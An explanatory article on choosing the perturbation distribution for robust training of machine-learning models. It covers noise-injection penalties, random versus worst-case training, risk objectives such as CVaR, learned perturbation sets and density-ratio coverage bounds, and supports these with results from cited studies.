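# How to choose the perturbation distribution in robust training

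## What training on random perturbations does

Robust training prepares a machine-learning model for conditions that differ from those in its training data. For example, a camera may produce grainier pictures in use than in the laboratory, or a robot may encounter a floor more slippery than the one in its simulator. One method is to randomly alter the training examples, keep their correct answers, and train on the altered versions. The choice of probability distribution for these alterations largely determines what the model becomes robust to.

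A perturbation here is a change to an input, activation, weight or environment under which the trainer still knows the desired output. Usually the correct output stays the same, in which case the task is invariant to the change. For example, a photograph of a cat should still be classified as a cat after grain is added. Occasionally the output changes in a known way, as when mirroring a driver's view of the road reverses the sign of the correct steering angle.

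Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023), in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, trace training on random perturbations to experiments in 1986 and 1988 in which noisy training signals improved generalisation. In the 1990s, several analyses, including Bishop's *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995), related small input noise to a penalty term in the loss. An (1996) objected that the equivalence is not exact. The idea of training with noise later spread to denoising autoencoders, which reconstruct clean data from corrupted data, and to dropout, which switches off hidden units at random.

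### The training objective

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with parameters θ on input x, y for the correct output, and L for the loss. Training on random perturbations means solving

minimise over θ:  E_(x,y) E_(δ∼Q) [ L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The outer average is over the data, and the inner one is over perturbations δ drawn from Q, the training distribution. (For a rotation or a change of friction, x + δ stands for x altered by δ.) For a neural network the inner average has no closed form, so the training loop draws a fresh δ each time it uses an example, and the averaging happens over many gradient steps. This slows training. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) noted in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* that training with noise takes many more presentations of the data than training without it.

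In use, the model meets perturbations from another distribution, P, the test distribution. The trainer chooses Q but may know P only roughly. The model's performance under P can be measured by its expected loss or by its probabilistic robustness. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that a random perturbation does not cause the classifier to err. Q covers P to the extent that it gives reasonable probability to the perturbations P produces. The density ratio, which is a perturbation's density under P divided by its density under Q, is high where coverage is poor.

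Q need not equal P. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) reports that models trained on the expected loss generalise well across perturbation distributions, so training doesn't require exact knowledge of P. If you are unsure whether sensor noise is Gaussian or uniform, a wrong guess may therefore do little harm. But the finding gives no reason to expect that training on pixel noise will make a model robust to rotations.

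Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) distinguish two reasons for perturbing the training data in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*. The first is that inputs will be corrupted at test time, as when a sensor fails or a search engine runs out of time to compute a feature. Q then stands in for P. The second is regularisation, which means preventing overfitting. Here the test data may be clean, and Q only imitates variation that a small training set misses. For regularisation, they require the corruption to be unbiased, so that corrupted copies of an input receive, on average, the same prediction as the clean one.

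### Where the perturbation enters

The most familiar method is to add Gaussian noise to every pixel of the input, where the noise level σ is the standard deviation per coordinate. Noise can also be added further inside the model. In a language model, one might add it to the embedding, the vector that represents a word, before the first layer processes it. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) studies Gaussian noise on the activations of every layer and derives an explicit penalty plus a remainder in higher-order derivatives. The penalty discourages functions with a lot of high-frequency content, meaning those that oscillate rapidly as the input changes.

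A third option is to perturb the weights. This prepares a model to run on a chip that stores weights as analogue voltages and reads them back with small errors. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2022) shows that small independent perturbations of each layer's parameters also produce explicit penalties. Finally, training can perturb the environment, for example by drawing a new friction coefficient for each of a robot's practice runs in a simulator.

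### The linear case

A linear model with squared loss shows exactly what the noise does. The prediction is w'x, where w is the vector of weights and the prime marks the transpose. Add noise δ with mean zero and covariance matrix S, independent of the example. The squared error becomes

(w'x + w'δ − y)² = (w'x − y)² + 2(w'x − y)w'δ + (w'δ)²

Averaging over δ removes the middle term, because δ has mean zero, and turns the last term into w'Sw. So

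expected loss = clean loss + w'Sw

Training on noisy inputs is therefore the same as training on clean inputs with a penalty on w, and the covariance of the noise sets the shape of that penalty. The penalty is large for components of w along directions in which the noise varies a lot, and zero along directions in which it never varies.

Two choices of Q can put the same variance on each input and still favour different models. Suppose a model predicts from two thermometer readings with weights w₁ and w₂. If the readings have independent errors, each with variance s², the penalty is s²(w₁² + w₂²), which shrinks both weights. If both readings instead shift by the same random amount, also with variance s², the penalty is s²(w₁ + w₂)², which is zero when w₂ = −w₁. The model can then use the difference between the readings without penalty, because the shared error cancels.

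When the input noise is isotropic (S = σ²I), the penalty is σ²‖w‖² and the procedure is ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the weight vector. The same calculation shows that the effect depends on where the noise is added. Noise of variance τ² on each weight of this linear model, rather than on its inputs, adds τ²‖x‖² to the loss. This term does not depend on w, so it does not change the solution. Weight noise affects the solution only when the model has further layers for the noise to pass through.

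The term w'Sw depends on Q only through its covariance S. A scale mixture, which draws a random noise level for each example and then draws noise at that level, therefore gives the same linear model as Gaussian noise whose variance equals the mixture's average variance. A heavy tail, meaning that large values are far more frequent than under a Gaussian, also makes no difference as long as the variance is finite. Yuan and colleagues study alpha-stable distributions, whose variance is infinite whenever the exponent α is below 2, so S does not exist in that case. In their image experiments, they clip pixels to the range from 0 to 1 after adding noise, which keeps the perturbation bounded.

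### Different corruptions, different penalties

van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features*, worked out the expected loss for a range of corruptions. The obvious procedure is to make M corrupted copies of every example and train on them all. Their method takes M to infinity and computes the average by formula, which for linear models with squared or exponential loss is possible exactly, at any noise level.

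With squared loss and independent corruption of each feature, the expected loss depends only on the mean and variance of each corrupted feature. When the corruption is unbiased, the added penalty is the sum over features of w_d² times the average corruption variance of feature d, where w_d is that feature's weight.

| Corruption of feature d | Variance | Penalty per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | σ² | σ²w_d² |
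| Laplace noise of scale λ | 2λ² | 2λ²w_d² |
| Blankout: zero with probability q, otherwise scaled up by 1/(1−q) | q/(1−q) · x_d² | q/(1−q) · w_d² · average of x_d² |
| Poisson: a random count with mean x_d | x_d | w_d² · average of x_d |

(The 2014 version prints q(1−q) in its closed-form solution for blankout; that is the variance without the scaling up.)

Training with Gaussian or Laplace noise is equivalent to ridge regression. Blankout and Poisson corruption give penalties that depend on the data. With word counts as features, both penalize the weights of frequent words more than those of rare words. Blankout penalizes frequent words more heavily than Poisson corruption does because its penalty scales with the square of the count.

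With exponential loss, the shape of the noise matters as well as its variance. For each feature, Gaussian noise multiplies the loss by exp(σ²w_d²/2), and Laplace noise multiplies it by 1/(1 − λ²w_d²). When the variances are equal (σ² = 2λ²), the two factors are nearly the same for small weights. At λ|w_d| = 0.9, however, the Gaussian factor is about 2.2 and the Laplace factor about 5.3, and the Laplace factor goes to infinity as λ|w_d| approaches 1. Because of its longer tail, Laplace noise therefore keeps each |w_d| below 1/λ, while Gaussian noise sets no such limit.

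In experiments, these differences affected test error. On Amazon product reviews, with about 2,000 training documents per task, the best classifiers trained with corrupted features cut test error by up to 22%, typically with blankout of around 80% of the words. In many runs the best additional ridge penalty was zero, which suggests that the corruption already provided enough regularisation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Poisson corruption reduced the error of the squared-loss classifier from 32.6% to 29.1%, while blankout reduced it only to 32.3%. With logistic loss, blankout did better than Poisson, with an error of 29.4% against 30.0%.

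They also tested handwritten digits with pixels deleted at random. With half the pixels deleted, training on blankout lowered the error by 40% for squared loss and 60% for logistic loss. For each deletion rate, they chose q on a validation set with the same rate, so these results apply when the trainer knows P fairly well.

### Small noise and large noise in neural networks

In a nonlinear model, the split into clean loss and penalty is only approximate. Bishop expanded the network's output as a Taylor series in the noise, which had variance η² on each input and was uncorrelated between inputs. To order η², the expected squared loss is the clean loss plus two terms. One contains the squared first derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, and the other contains the second derivatives multiplied by the prediction error.

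The second term is awkward, since it can be negative, but it drops out at the solution. At the minimum the network's output differs from the average target at x only by an amount of order η², so the term, which already carries a factor η², contributes only at order η⁴. What remains is a penalty proportional to

η² · Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i)²

averaged over the data. It belongs to the Tikhonov family of penalties on the derivatives of a function, hence the title of the paper. For noise with a general covariance the same expansion gives g'Sg, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. In a linear model g is simply w, and the earlier result returns.

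For classification with cross-entropy loss, Bishop finds a penalty on the same squared derivatives, divided by f(1 − f), where f is the predicted probability. This equals f(1 − f) times the squared slope of the logit, the score before conversion to a probability. For a given slope, the penalty is therefore largest when f is 1/2 and nearly zero when f is close to 0 or 1.

The equivalence holds only if the noise is small, the data plentiful, and the network flexible enough to reach the average target. According to Yuan and colleagues, An objected that earlier analyses had missed a term that depends on the fitting residuals. *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning* (2022) adds that the series expansion becomes questionable for large noise, and that it needs corrections when noise carries a unit across the kink of a piecewise function such as ReLU. A derivative at x describes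 the function only close to x, so it may not reveal a decision boundary that is farther away but still within the noise's range.

For squared loss at any noise level, the best possible output at a noisy point is the average of the correct outputs for all the clean inputs that could have produced that point, weighted by how likely each input was. Reed and colleagues describe this as blurring the target function by convolving it with the noise density. As the noise grows, more distant examples enter the average.

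In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced each pixel with uniform noise with probability p during training and tested on clean images. At p = 0.75, people can hardly recognise the digits, yet small networks still classified about 80–90% of clean MNIST digits correctly. The paper also shows that, for infinitely wide networks with squared loss, the class-dependent signal close to pure noise reduces to comparing a test image with the average training image of each class. This signal depends on the noise only through its mean and variance. Very strong noise therefore leaves a cruder rule, rather than the smoothed version of a detailed rule that Bishop's penalty would suggest, and class averages will not be enough for some tasks.

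### Random and worst-case perturbations

Worst-case training, also known as adversarial training, replaces the inner average with a maximum:

minimise over θ:  E_(x,y) [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Adversarial training needs only a set of allowed perturbations, not a distribution over them. Here the set contains every perturbation δ of length at most ε. In the linear model with squared loss, the most damaging δ points along w and shifts the prediction by ε‖w‖, so the inner maximum is (|w'x − y| + ε‖w‖)². A random δ of the same length in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w and typically shifts the prediction by only about ε‖w‖/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, this shift is about 55 times smaller than the worst case.

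*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers are about √d times more robust to random noise than to worst-case perturbations, where d is the input dimension. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends this relation to nonlinear classifiers and to an intermediate case in which the adversary can search only a random subspace. A model can therefore withstand nearly all random noise and still misclassify a point very close to the original input.

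In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of robustness on the same models. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. The attack is a 20-step gradient search for the worst perturbation. The noise columns give the percentage of random perturbations under which an image is still classified correctly, counting only images the model classifies correctly when clean.

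| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Uniform noise, radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 0.00 | 97.64 | 76.19 | 47.07 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.05 | 99.12 | 90.92 | 70.48 |
| Worst-case | 83.83 | 49.46 | 99.63 | 97.89 | 94.85 |

Noise training did almost nothing against the attack. Worst-case training helped against both the attack and noise, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness to random noise generally comes with it. However, the scoring favors the worst-case model because it excludes images a model misclassifies before perturbation, and that model has about ten points less clean accuracy. Multiplying the noise scores by clean accuracy gives a rough accuracy over all images. By this measure, the noise-trained model leads by 93% to 84% at radius 0.03 and by 86% to 82% at 0.08, but trails by 66% to 80% at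 0.12. It also trained faster, taking 3 seconds per epoch compared with 30 for the worst-case model.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes an intermediate goal of robustness to most perturbations rather than all. One way to do this is to minimise the average loss over the worst fraction of random draws. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, this method did slightly worse under uniform noise than ordinary noise training and took about twenty times as long to train.

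Changing Q had a larger effect. Training on Gaussian noise instead of uniform noise raised the score under uniform noise of radius 0.12 from 70.48 to 85.32, with clean accuracy still at 93.32%. On the rough all-image figure, this matches worst-case training at 80%. The likely reason is that Gaussian noise is harsher at the same nominal radius. The standard model keeps only 30.6% of its correct answers under Gaussian noise, compared with 47.07% under uniform noise.

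## Describing the perturbations to expect and how much the rare ones matter

Choosing Q starts with describing P: which kinds of perturbation the model will encounter, how strong they get, how often each strength occurs, and whether the correct output stays the same. For a camera that reads handwritten digits on parcels, the perturbations might include grain, blur, dim light and tilt. Each needs a measurable strength, such as the width of the blur in pixels. Most also have a strength at which the correct answer changes or no longer exists. An 8 becomes unreadable with enough blur, and a 6 rotated by half a turn becomes a 9.

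*A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) shows how perturbations that change the correct label can lower accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on a fraction a of clean inputs, and a perturbation changes its prediction with probability b and the correct label with probability c. Its accuracy on perturbed inputs is then at least a − b − c. With 95% clean accuracy, 3% changed predictions and 2% changed labels, accuracy is at least 90%. Robust training can reduce b, but c depends only on the perturbations. Training with the old label after the correct one has changed also teaches the model wrong answers.

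### Where the description comes from

Measuring the device is the most direct method. Photographing a still scene a hundred times shows the sensor's noise, including any correlation between pixels, but only under laboratory conditions. Logs from deployed devices show which conditions occur and how often, though they usually lack both a clean version of the input and the correct answer. They also provide little information about rare events. A perturbation with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 independent records. If a perturbation never appears in n independent records, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is about 3/n.

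Simulators can generate any number of labelled examples, including severe ones that would be dangerous to collect, but they contain only the effects someone programmed, at frequencies someone chose. Pairs of clean and perturbed examples show a real effect without anyone having to describe it, but they take work to collect. It often makes sense to take frequencies from logs, the form of the perturbation from measurements or pairs, and severe cases from a simulator.

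A formula is enough to describe some perturbations. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) write a perturbed input as G(x, δ), where δ holds the parameters of the change, such as the angle of a rotation. Nobody has a comparable formula for adding snow to a photograph, so for changes like this Robey et al. learn G from data.

### Learning perturbations from examples

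Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn from pairs, using a generative model called a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder receives a clean example x and its perturbed version, and compresses what it needs to reproduce the change into a short code z. A decoder g then reconstructs the perturbed version from x and z. A penalty keeps the codes close to a normal distribution that a third network predicts from x alone. After training, the decoder can perturb a new x with any code, which gives the perturbation set

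S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ r }

with z measured relative to the predicted mean and spread. The radius r bounds the strength, and real data can guide its choice. In their experiments on corrupted images, the radii 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the encoded examples.

"Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning" proposes two checks on a learned perturbation set. The set should contain a close match for each real perturbed example, since worst-case training would otherwise miss some real perturbations. Sampling from the set at random should also produce the real perturbations with reasonable probability, which matters when training on random draws. The paper proves that an autoencoder that fits its training objective well approximately meets both conditions.

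The main test used 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column gives accuracy under a search for the worst perturbation in the learned set at r = 3.9.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Three corruptions not in training | Worst case in learned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 |
| Real corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 |
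| Random samples from learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 |
| Worst case in learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 |

Training on random samples from the learned set worked better than training on the corrupted images the generator had learned from, perhaps because the generator also produces intermediate corruptions. The last column is biased toward the bottom two rows, whose models were trained on images from the same generator.

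The result did not hold for lighting, where the task was to label the material at each pixel in photographs of about a thousand scenes under 25 lighting conditions. Training on the real photographs gave 45.2% accuracy under changed lighting, while training on samples from the learned set gave 41.5%. Worst-case training on the learned set helped only against the worst case, raising accuracy at the largest radius from 27.1% to 35.4%. When real pairs are available, it is therefore worth also trying to train on them directly.

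Robey and colleagues train G without paired images. They take one set of images without the perturbation and another with it, then train G to perturb images from the first set so that their distribution resembles that of the second. Matching distributions alone does not guarantee that a stop sign remains a stop sign, so for G they use MUNIT, an existing image-translation network that encodes the content of an image separately from conditions such as weather.

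On traffic sign images with perturbations graded by severity, they learned G from unperturbed and level 2 images, then tested at levels 3 to 5. Their classifier trained on the most damaging of ten random draws of δ. At level 5 it reached 70.7% accuracy in snow and 70.1% in haze, compared with 60.9% and 47.5% for ordinary training on labelled unperturbed and level 2 images. At level 3 the gain in snow was only 1.5 points. A learned perturbation can also transfer to other data. A brightness change learned on one set of traffic signs raised accuracy on another from 47.6% to 73.0%.

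They also tested on 50 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Training on random draws from G raised accuracy under a brightness corruption from 26.9% to 53.0%. The comparison with AugMix, a method that mixes standard image transformations, is less reliable. AugMix scores about 1% or less in three of five rows, below the 2% expected from guessing among 50 classes, which suggests a fault in that baseline.

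Searching G for the worst δ did not consistently beat drawing δ at random. Under a brightness shift, gradient search did better on German traffic signs (64.8% versus 48.3%), while random draws did better on photographed house numbers (69.5% versus 52.2%).

### How objectives weight a rare perturbation

Suppose one perturbation has probability 0.001 and causes a loss of 10, and all others cause no loss. It adds only 0.01 to the average loss, so training that minimizes the average may not fix it if doing so would slightly raise the other losses. Worst-case training minimizes the maximum loss, which is 10 here and would still be 10 if the perturbation's probability were one in a billion.

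Several objectives lie between these two. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2025 benchmark, describe a general form that replaces the inner average over δ with a risk function R:

minimise over θ:  E_(x,y) [ R( L(f(x + δ; θ), y), δ ∼ Q ) ]

The table applies several choices of R to the example.

| Risk function | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average | E[L] | 0.01 |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.01 | smallest u such that L exceeds u with probability at most ρ | 0 |
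| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), ρ = 0.01 | average loss over the worst fraction ρ of draws | 1 |
| Soft maximum, t = 1 | (1/t) log E[exp(tL)] | 3.1 |
| Power mean, q = 10 | (E[L^q])^(1/q) | 5.0 |
| Maximum | largest L | 10 |

The harmful perturbation has no effect on the quantile at ρ = 0.01, but the quantile jumps to 10 once ρ falls below 0.001. CVaR changes gradually. At ρ = 0.01, the harmful perturbation makes up a tenth of the worst 1% of draws, so CVaR gives it 100 times the weight that the average does.

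*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that CVaR equals the expected loss under a worst-case reweighting of the original distribution Q. The reweighting may multiply the probability of any perturbation by at most 1/ρ. For a fixed model, CVaR at ρ = 0.01 is therefore an upper bound on the expected loss under every P whose density ratio to Q never exceeds 100. CVaR does not protect against perturbations that Q never produces. Changing Q itself, for example to a heavy-tailed distribution, can also give rare cases more weight.

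### The cost of estimating rare losses

Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), propose the power mean, which equals the average loss at q = 1 and approaches the maximum loss as q grows. But with a larger q, it depends more on a few high losses that random sampling may never find. In the example above, 50 random draws miss the harmful perturbation 95% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

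Their remedy is path sampling. Write μ for the density of the perturbations, and let p(δ | t) be proportional to L(δ)^t μ(δ). At t = 0 this is the original distribution, and as t rises it concentrates on harmful perturbations. The derivative of the logarithm of E[L^t] with respect to t is the average of log L under p(δ | t). Integrating from 0 to q and dividing by q gives

log (E[L^q])^(1/q) = (1/q) ∫₀^q E_(δ∼p(δ|t)) [ log L(δ) ] dt

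The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses at samples drawn while t rises from 0 to q. The samples come from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a random search guided by the gradient of the loss.

Plain sampling and path sampling both underestimate the power mean when they miss high losses, so the higher estimate is generally the better one. For a standard CIFAR-10 model under bounded pixel noise, the estimated power mean at q = 1,000 was 1.2 with plain sampling and 5.0 with path sampling. A gradient attack found an average worst-case loss of 18.1. The gap between the two estimates was smaller for a handful of geometric changes, such as small rotations and crops, because random sampling covers a space with few dimensions far better than one with thousands. Plain sampling gave 3.9 and path sampling gave 4.9, with a worst case of 5.6.

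The choice of q can change which model looks best. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on random noise had a lower estimated loss than a worst-case-trained model at q = 1 (0.41 against 0.73) and q = 10 (0.55 against 0.73), but a higher loss at q = 100 (1.49 against 0.74).

Training on the power mean is harder than measuring it. On MNIST at q = 1,000, the loss under attack was 1.65 after training with path sampling, 3.49 with plain sampling and 0.27 with worst-case training. At q = 10, plain sampling did better under attack than path sampling. On CIFAR-10, the number of samples required made training difficult, and Rice and colleagues leave open how best to estimate the objective during training.

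### Robustness to most perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, start from the quantile instead. Its parameter ρ has a plain meaning: the fraction of perturbations around each input that the trainer agrees to ignore. The quantile is hard to optimise, so they minimise CVaR, its tightest convex upper bound:

CVaR = min over α of  α + E[ max(L − α, 0) ] / ρ

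For each training example, the algorithm draws M perturbations, adjusts the threshold α over a few steps, and updates the model using only the draws whose loss exceeds α. About ρM draws therefore contribute to the update. At ρ = 0.01, M must be 100 for an average of one draw per example to contribute.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent for uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value. They chose the training ρ by cross-validation.

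| Training | Clean | Average under noise | Images correct on at least 99% of perturbations | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Uniform noise | 94.21 | 91.15 | 79.19 | 1.08 |
| Worst-case | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| CVaR | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

CVaR training kept nearly all the clean accuracy and beat the best alternative tested by 5.65 points on the 99% measure, though the paper's text puts the lead at more than six points. On MNIST the lead was only 0.2 points.

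These results are in tension with the 2025 benchmark, in which CVaR training did slightly worse than ordinary noise training. The two studies used different measures, and their noise baselines also performed differently. Training on uniform noise brought no improvement under the same noise in the experiment by Robey and colleagues, but it clearly helped at a similar radius in the benchmark. Robey and colleagues' baseline may have been weak, so it remains unclear whether CVaR training improves on well-tuned noise training.

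Their theory explains why a classifier can be robust to most perturbations with so little loss of accuracy. For two Gaussian classes and uniform perturbations in a ball of radius ε, the best linear classifier that ignores a fraction ρ of perturbations needs to allow for a shift of v rather than ε, where v is the distance from the centre to a cap containing a fraction ρ of the ball. In 3,072 dimensions and with ρ = 0.01, v is only about 0.04ε. Like noise training, allowing for such a small shift gives no defence against attacks. In eight dimensions, the number of parameters Robey and colleagues used for their learned perturbations in 2020, v would be about 0.69ε. Guarding against 99% of perturbations therefore means allowing for a much larger shift, relative to ε, when the perturbation set is low-dimensional.

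### Recent objectives

A hybrid method from 2025 searches for adversarial examples, as worst-case training does, but of those it finds, it trains on the one surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples. Removing a large region raises the probability of a correct answer more than removing a small one. Zhang and colleagues, who include the method in their benchmark, find that it combines the advantages of worst-case and probabilistic training but trains slowly.

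In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), Zhang and colleagues oversample harmful perturbations, then weight each one in proportion to exp(−cL), where L is the loss and c is a constant, to keep extreme losses from dominating. They report that this consistently improves probabilistic robustness. The weights exactly cancel the oversampling, so with unlimited draws the gradient is the same as in ordinary Gaussian noise training. Any advantage over noise training must come from using a finite number of draws.

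Their lower bound on robustness also supports plain averaging. A misclassified input has a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so the probability of error is at most the average loss divided by 0.69. An average loss of 0.05 under noise limits errors to about 7%. If all errors are equally serious and only their total matters, averaging over a Q close to P is a sensible objective. CVaR is a better fit when each input must be reliable or a few failures would be very serious. Worst-case training is a better fit when an opponent chooses the perturbation.

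Objectives that emphasise high losses also make labelling mistakes more harmful. Suppose 0.5% of draws change the correct label and the trainer keeps the old one. A better model has a higher loss on those draws, and at ρ = 0.01 they could make up half of the draws CVaR training learns from. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) analyses an estimator that uses medians of group averages to tolerate a fraction of corrupted data, but finds it impractical in high dimensions. For large models, checking the highest-loss perturbations by eye is a simpler safeguard.

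## Checking that training covers the test perturbations

When Q differs from P, the density ratio limits how much the mismatch can hurt performance. This limit can be low enough to be useful for perturbations with a few dimensions. For noise on thousands of pixels, it is far too high to be useful, and only experiments can show whether robustness to one perturbation carries over to another.

### A guarantee from the density ratio

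Write p and q for the probability densities of P and Q. For a fixed model whose loss L(δ) is never negative,

E_P[L] = ∫ p(δ) L(δ) dδ = ∫ q(δ) · [p(δ)/q(δ)] · L(δ) dδ = E_Q[ (p/q) · L ]

The loss under P is therefore the loss under Q with each perturbation reweighted by its density ratio. If the ratio never exceeds M, then

E_P[L] ≤ M · E_Q[L]

Where P has mass and Q has none, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A model could have zero loss on every training perturbation and still fail on all of these. If they are rare, a longer version of the bound helps. Suppose the ratio is at most M except on a set of perturbations with probability m under P, and the loss never exceeds c. Then

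E_P[L] ≤ M · E_Q[L] + m · c

Suppose the tilts of parcels under a digit-reading camera follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. If training draws tilts uniformly between −30 and 30 degrees, the density ratio peaks at M = 4.8, and almost no parcel falls outside the range. An error rate of 1% under Q then guarantees an error rate of at most 4.8% under P. Training between −10 and 10 degrees lowers M to 1.6, but 4.6% of parcels tilt further than that, so the same 1% error under Q guarantees at most 1.6% + 4.6% = 6.2%. Too wide a range also weakens the guarantee, since training between −90 and 90 degrees raises M to 14.

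The true error would reach these limits only in unlikely cases. For the widest range, all the mistakes would have to occur near zero tilt, where a digit is easiest to read.

E_Q[L] must be the loss on new examples, because a network can fit its training images much better than new ones. Wang, Webb and Rainforth measured the difference on CIFAR-10 in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. A network trained on uniform noise classified 98.1% of noisy training images correctly, but only 92.4% of noisy test images. The gap between training and test accuracy never exceeded about 8 points under random noise, but it was 27 points for the worst-case-trained network under attack, which classified 67.3% of training images and 40.1% of test images correctly.

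### Gaussian noise in many dimensions

Let P and Q both be Gaussian noise on d inputs, with noise levels σ_P and σ_Q. The density ratio is

p(δ)/q(δ) = (σ_Q/σ_P)^d · exp( −½‖δ‖² · (1/σ_P² − 1/σ_Q²) )

If σ_Q is at least σ_P, the exponent is never positive, so the ratio is largest at δ = 0, where it equals (σ_Q/σ_P)^d. For a training level of 0.3 and a test level of 0.2 in 10 dimensions, M is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. An average loss of 0.001 under Q then guarantees an average loss of at most 0.058 under P. At the same levels, M is about 10⁵⁴¹ for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs. M would fall to 2 only if the training level exceeded the test level by no more than 0.02%.

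If σ_Q is smaller than σ_P, the exponent is positive and the ratio grows without limit as δ gets longer. M is then infinite even in one dimension, although the version of the bound with m and c can still give a guarantee when d is small.

The density ratio is about 10¹⁷⁰ even at a typical draw from P, which almost never lands near δ = 0. In many dimensions, the length of Gaussian noise is nearly always close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. In 3,072 dimensions, noise at level 0.2 has a length of about 11.1, give or take 0.14, and noise at level 0.3 has a length of about 16.6, give or take 0.21. Because these ranges are so far apart, strong pixel noise in practice never includes weak pixel noise, unlike a range of tilts from −30 to 30 degrees, which includes the smaller tilts.

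Training can cover the test distribution P by including it in a mixture. If the training distribution Q produces P's perturbations a fraction w of the time, then q is at least w times p everywhere, so M is at most 1/w in any number of dimensions. For example, training that picks one of five noise levels with equal probability has M ≤ 5 for each of those levels. Leaving half of the training images clean guarantees that the clean loss is at most twice the average training loss. The bound does not cover noise levels between the five, although in practice a network that does well at levels 0.12 and 0.18 is unlikely to fail at 0.15.

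The CIFAR-10 results of Wang and colleagues show that, for pixel noise, we can infer little about test accuracy from formal coverage alone. They trained and tested on uniform noise of two radii, measured on normalised pixel values, where 0.157 is roughly 8/255 on the usual scale. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Noise of radius 0.157 | Noise of radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
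| Standard | 92.9 | 89.4 | 57.6 |
| Uniform noise, radius 0.157 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 76.0 |
| Uniform noise, radius 0.5 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 |
| Worst-case, radius 0.157 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 86.1 |

Noise of radius 0.5 has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁴⁵ of staying within 0.157 on every input value. Training at 0.157 therefore covers practically none of the stronger noise, but it raised accuracy on that noise by 18 points. Training at 0.5 covers every perturbation of radius 0.157, but it gave slightly lower accuracy on the weaker noise than training without noise. Accuracy under noise depends on which image features the network learns to rely on, and the density ratio does not measure that.

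### Failures to transfer

The bound is useless when the training and test perturbations are of different kinds. For example, independent pixel noise has zero probability of producing the smooth pattern of fog, so the density ratio is infinite. Training on noise might still help with fog if it made the network rely on features that fog leaves intact.

In many experiments, training on one perturbation has not helped with a different one. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained image networks on one distortion at a time and tested them on others. Training on one distortion sometimes helped slightly with another and sometimes did harm. Networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, were close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount from a fixed range to each pixel. The reverse was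 also true. Networks trained on eight distortions together were highly accurate on all eight, but when the training left out one of these two noises, accuracy on that noise was only around 11 to 14%.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains another pattern of failures by splitting images into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, whereas independent pixel noise spreads its energy evenly. The noise therefore obscures the high frequencies first, and a network trained on noisy images learns to rely on the low ones.

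Gaussian noise training helps against corruptions that mainly affect high frequencies, such as other pixel noise and many kinds of blur. Fog and loss of contrast mainly affect low frequencies, and Gaussian noise training lowered accuracy on both in the experiments of Yin and colleagues. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that worst-case training helped more than Gaussian noise training against blur but less against noise.

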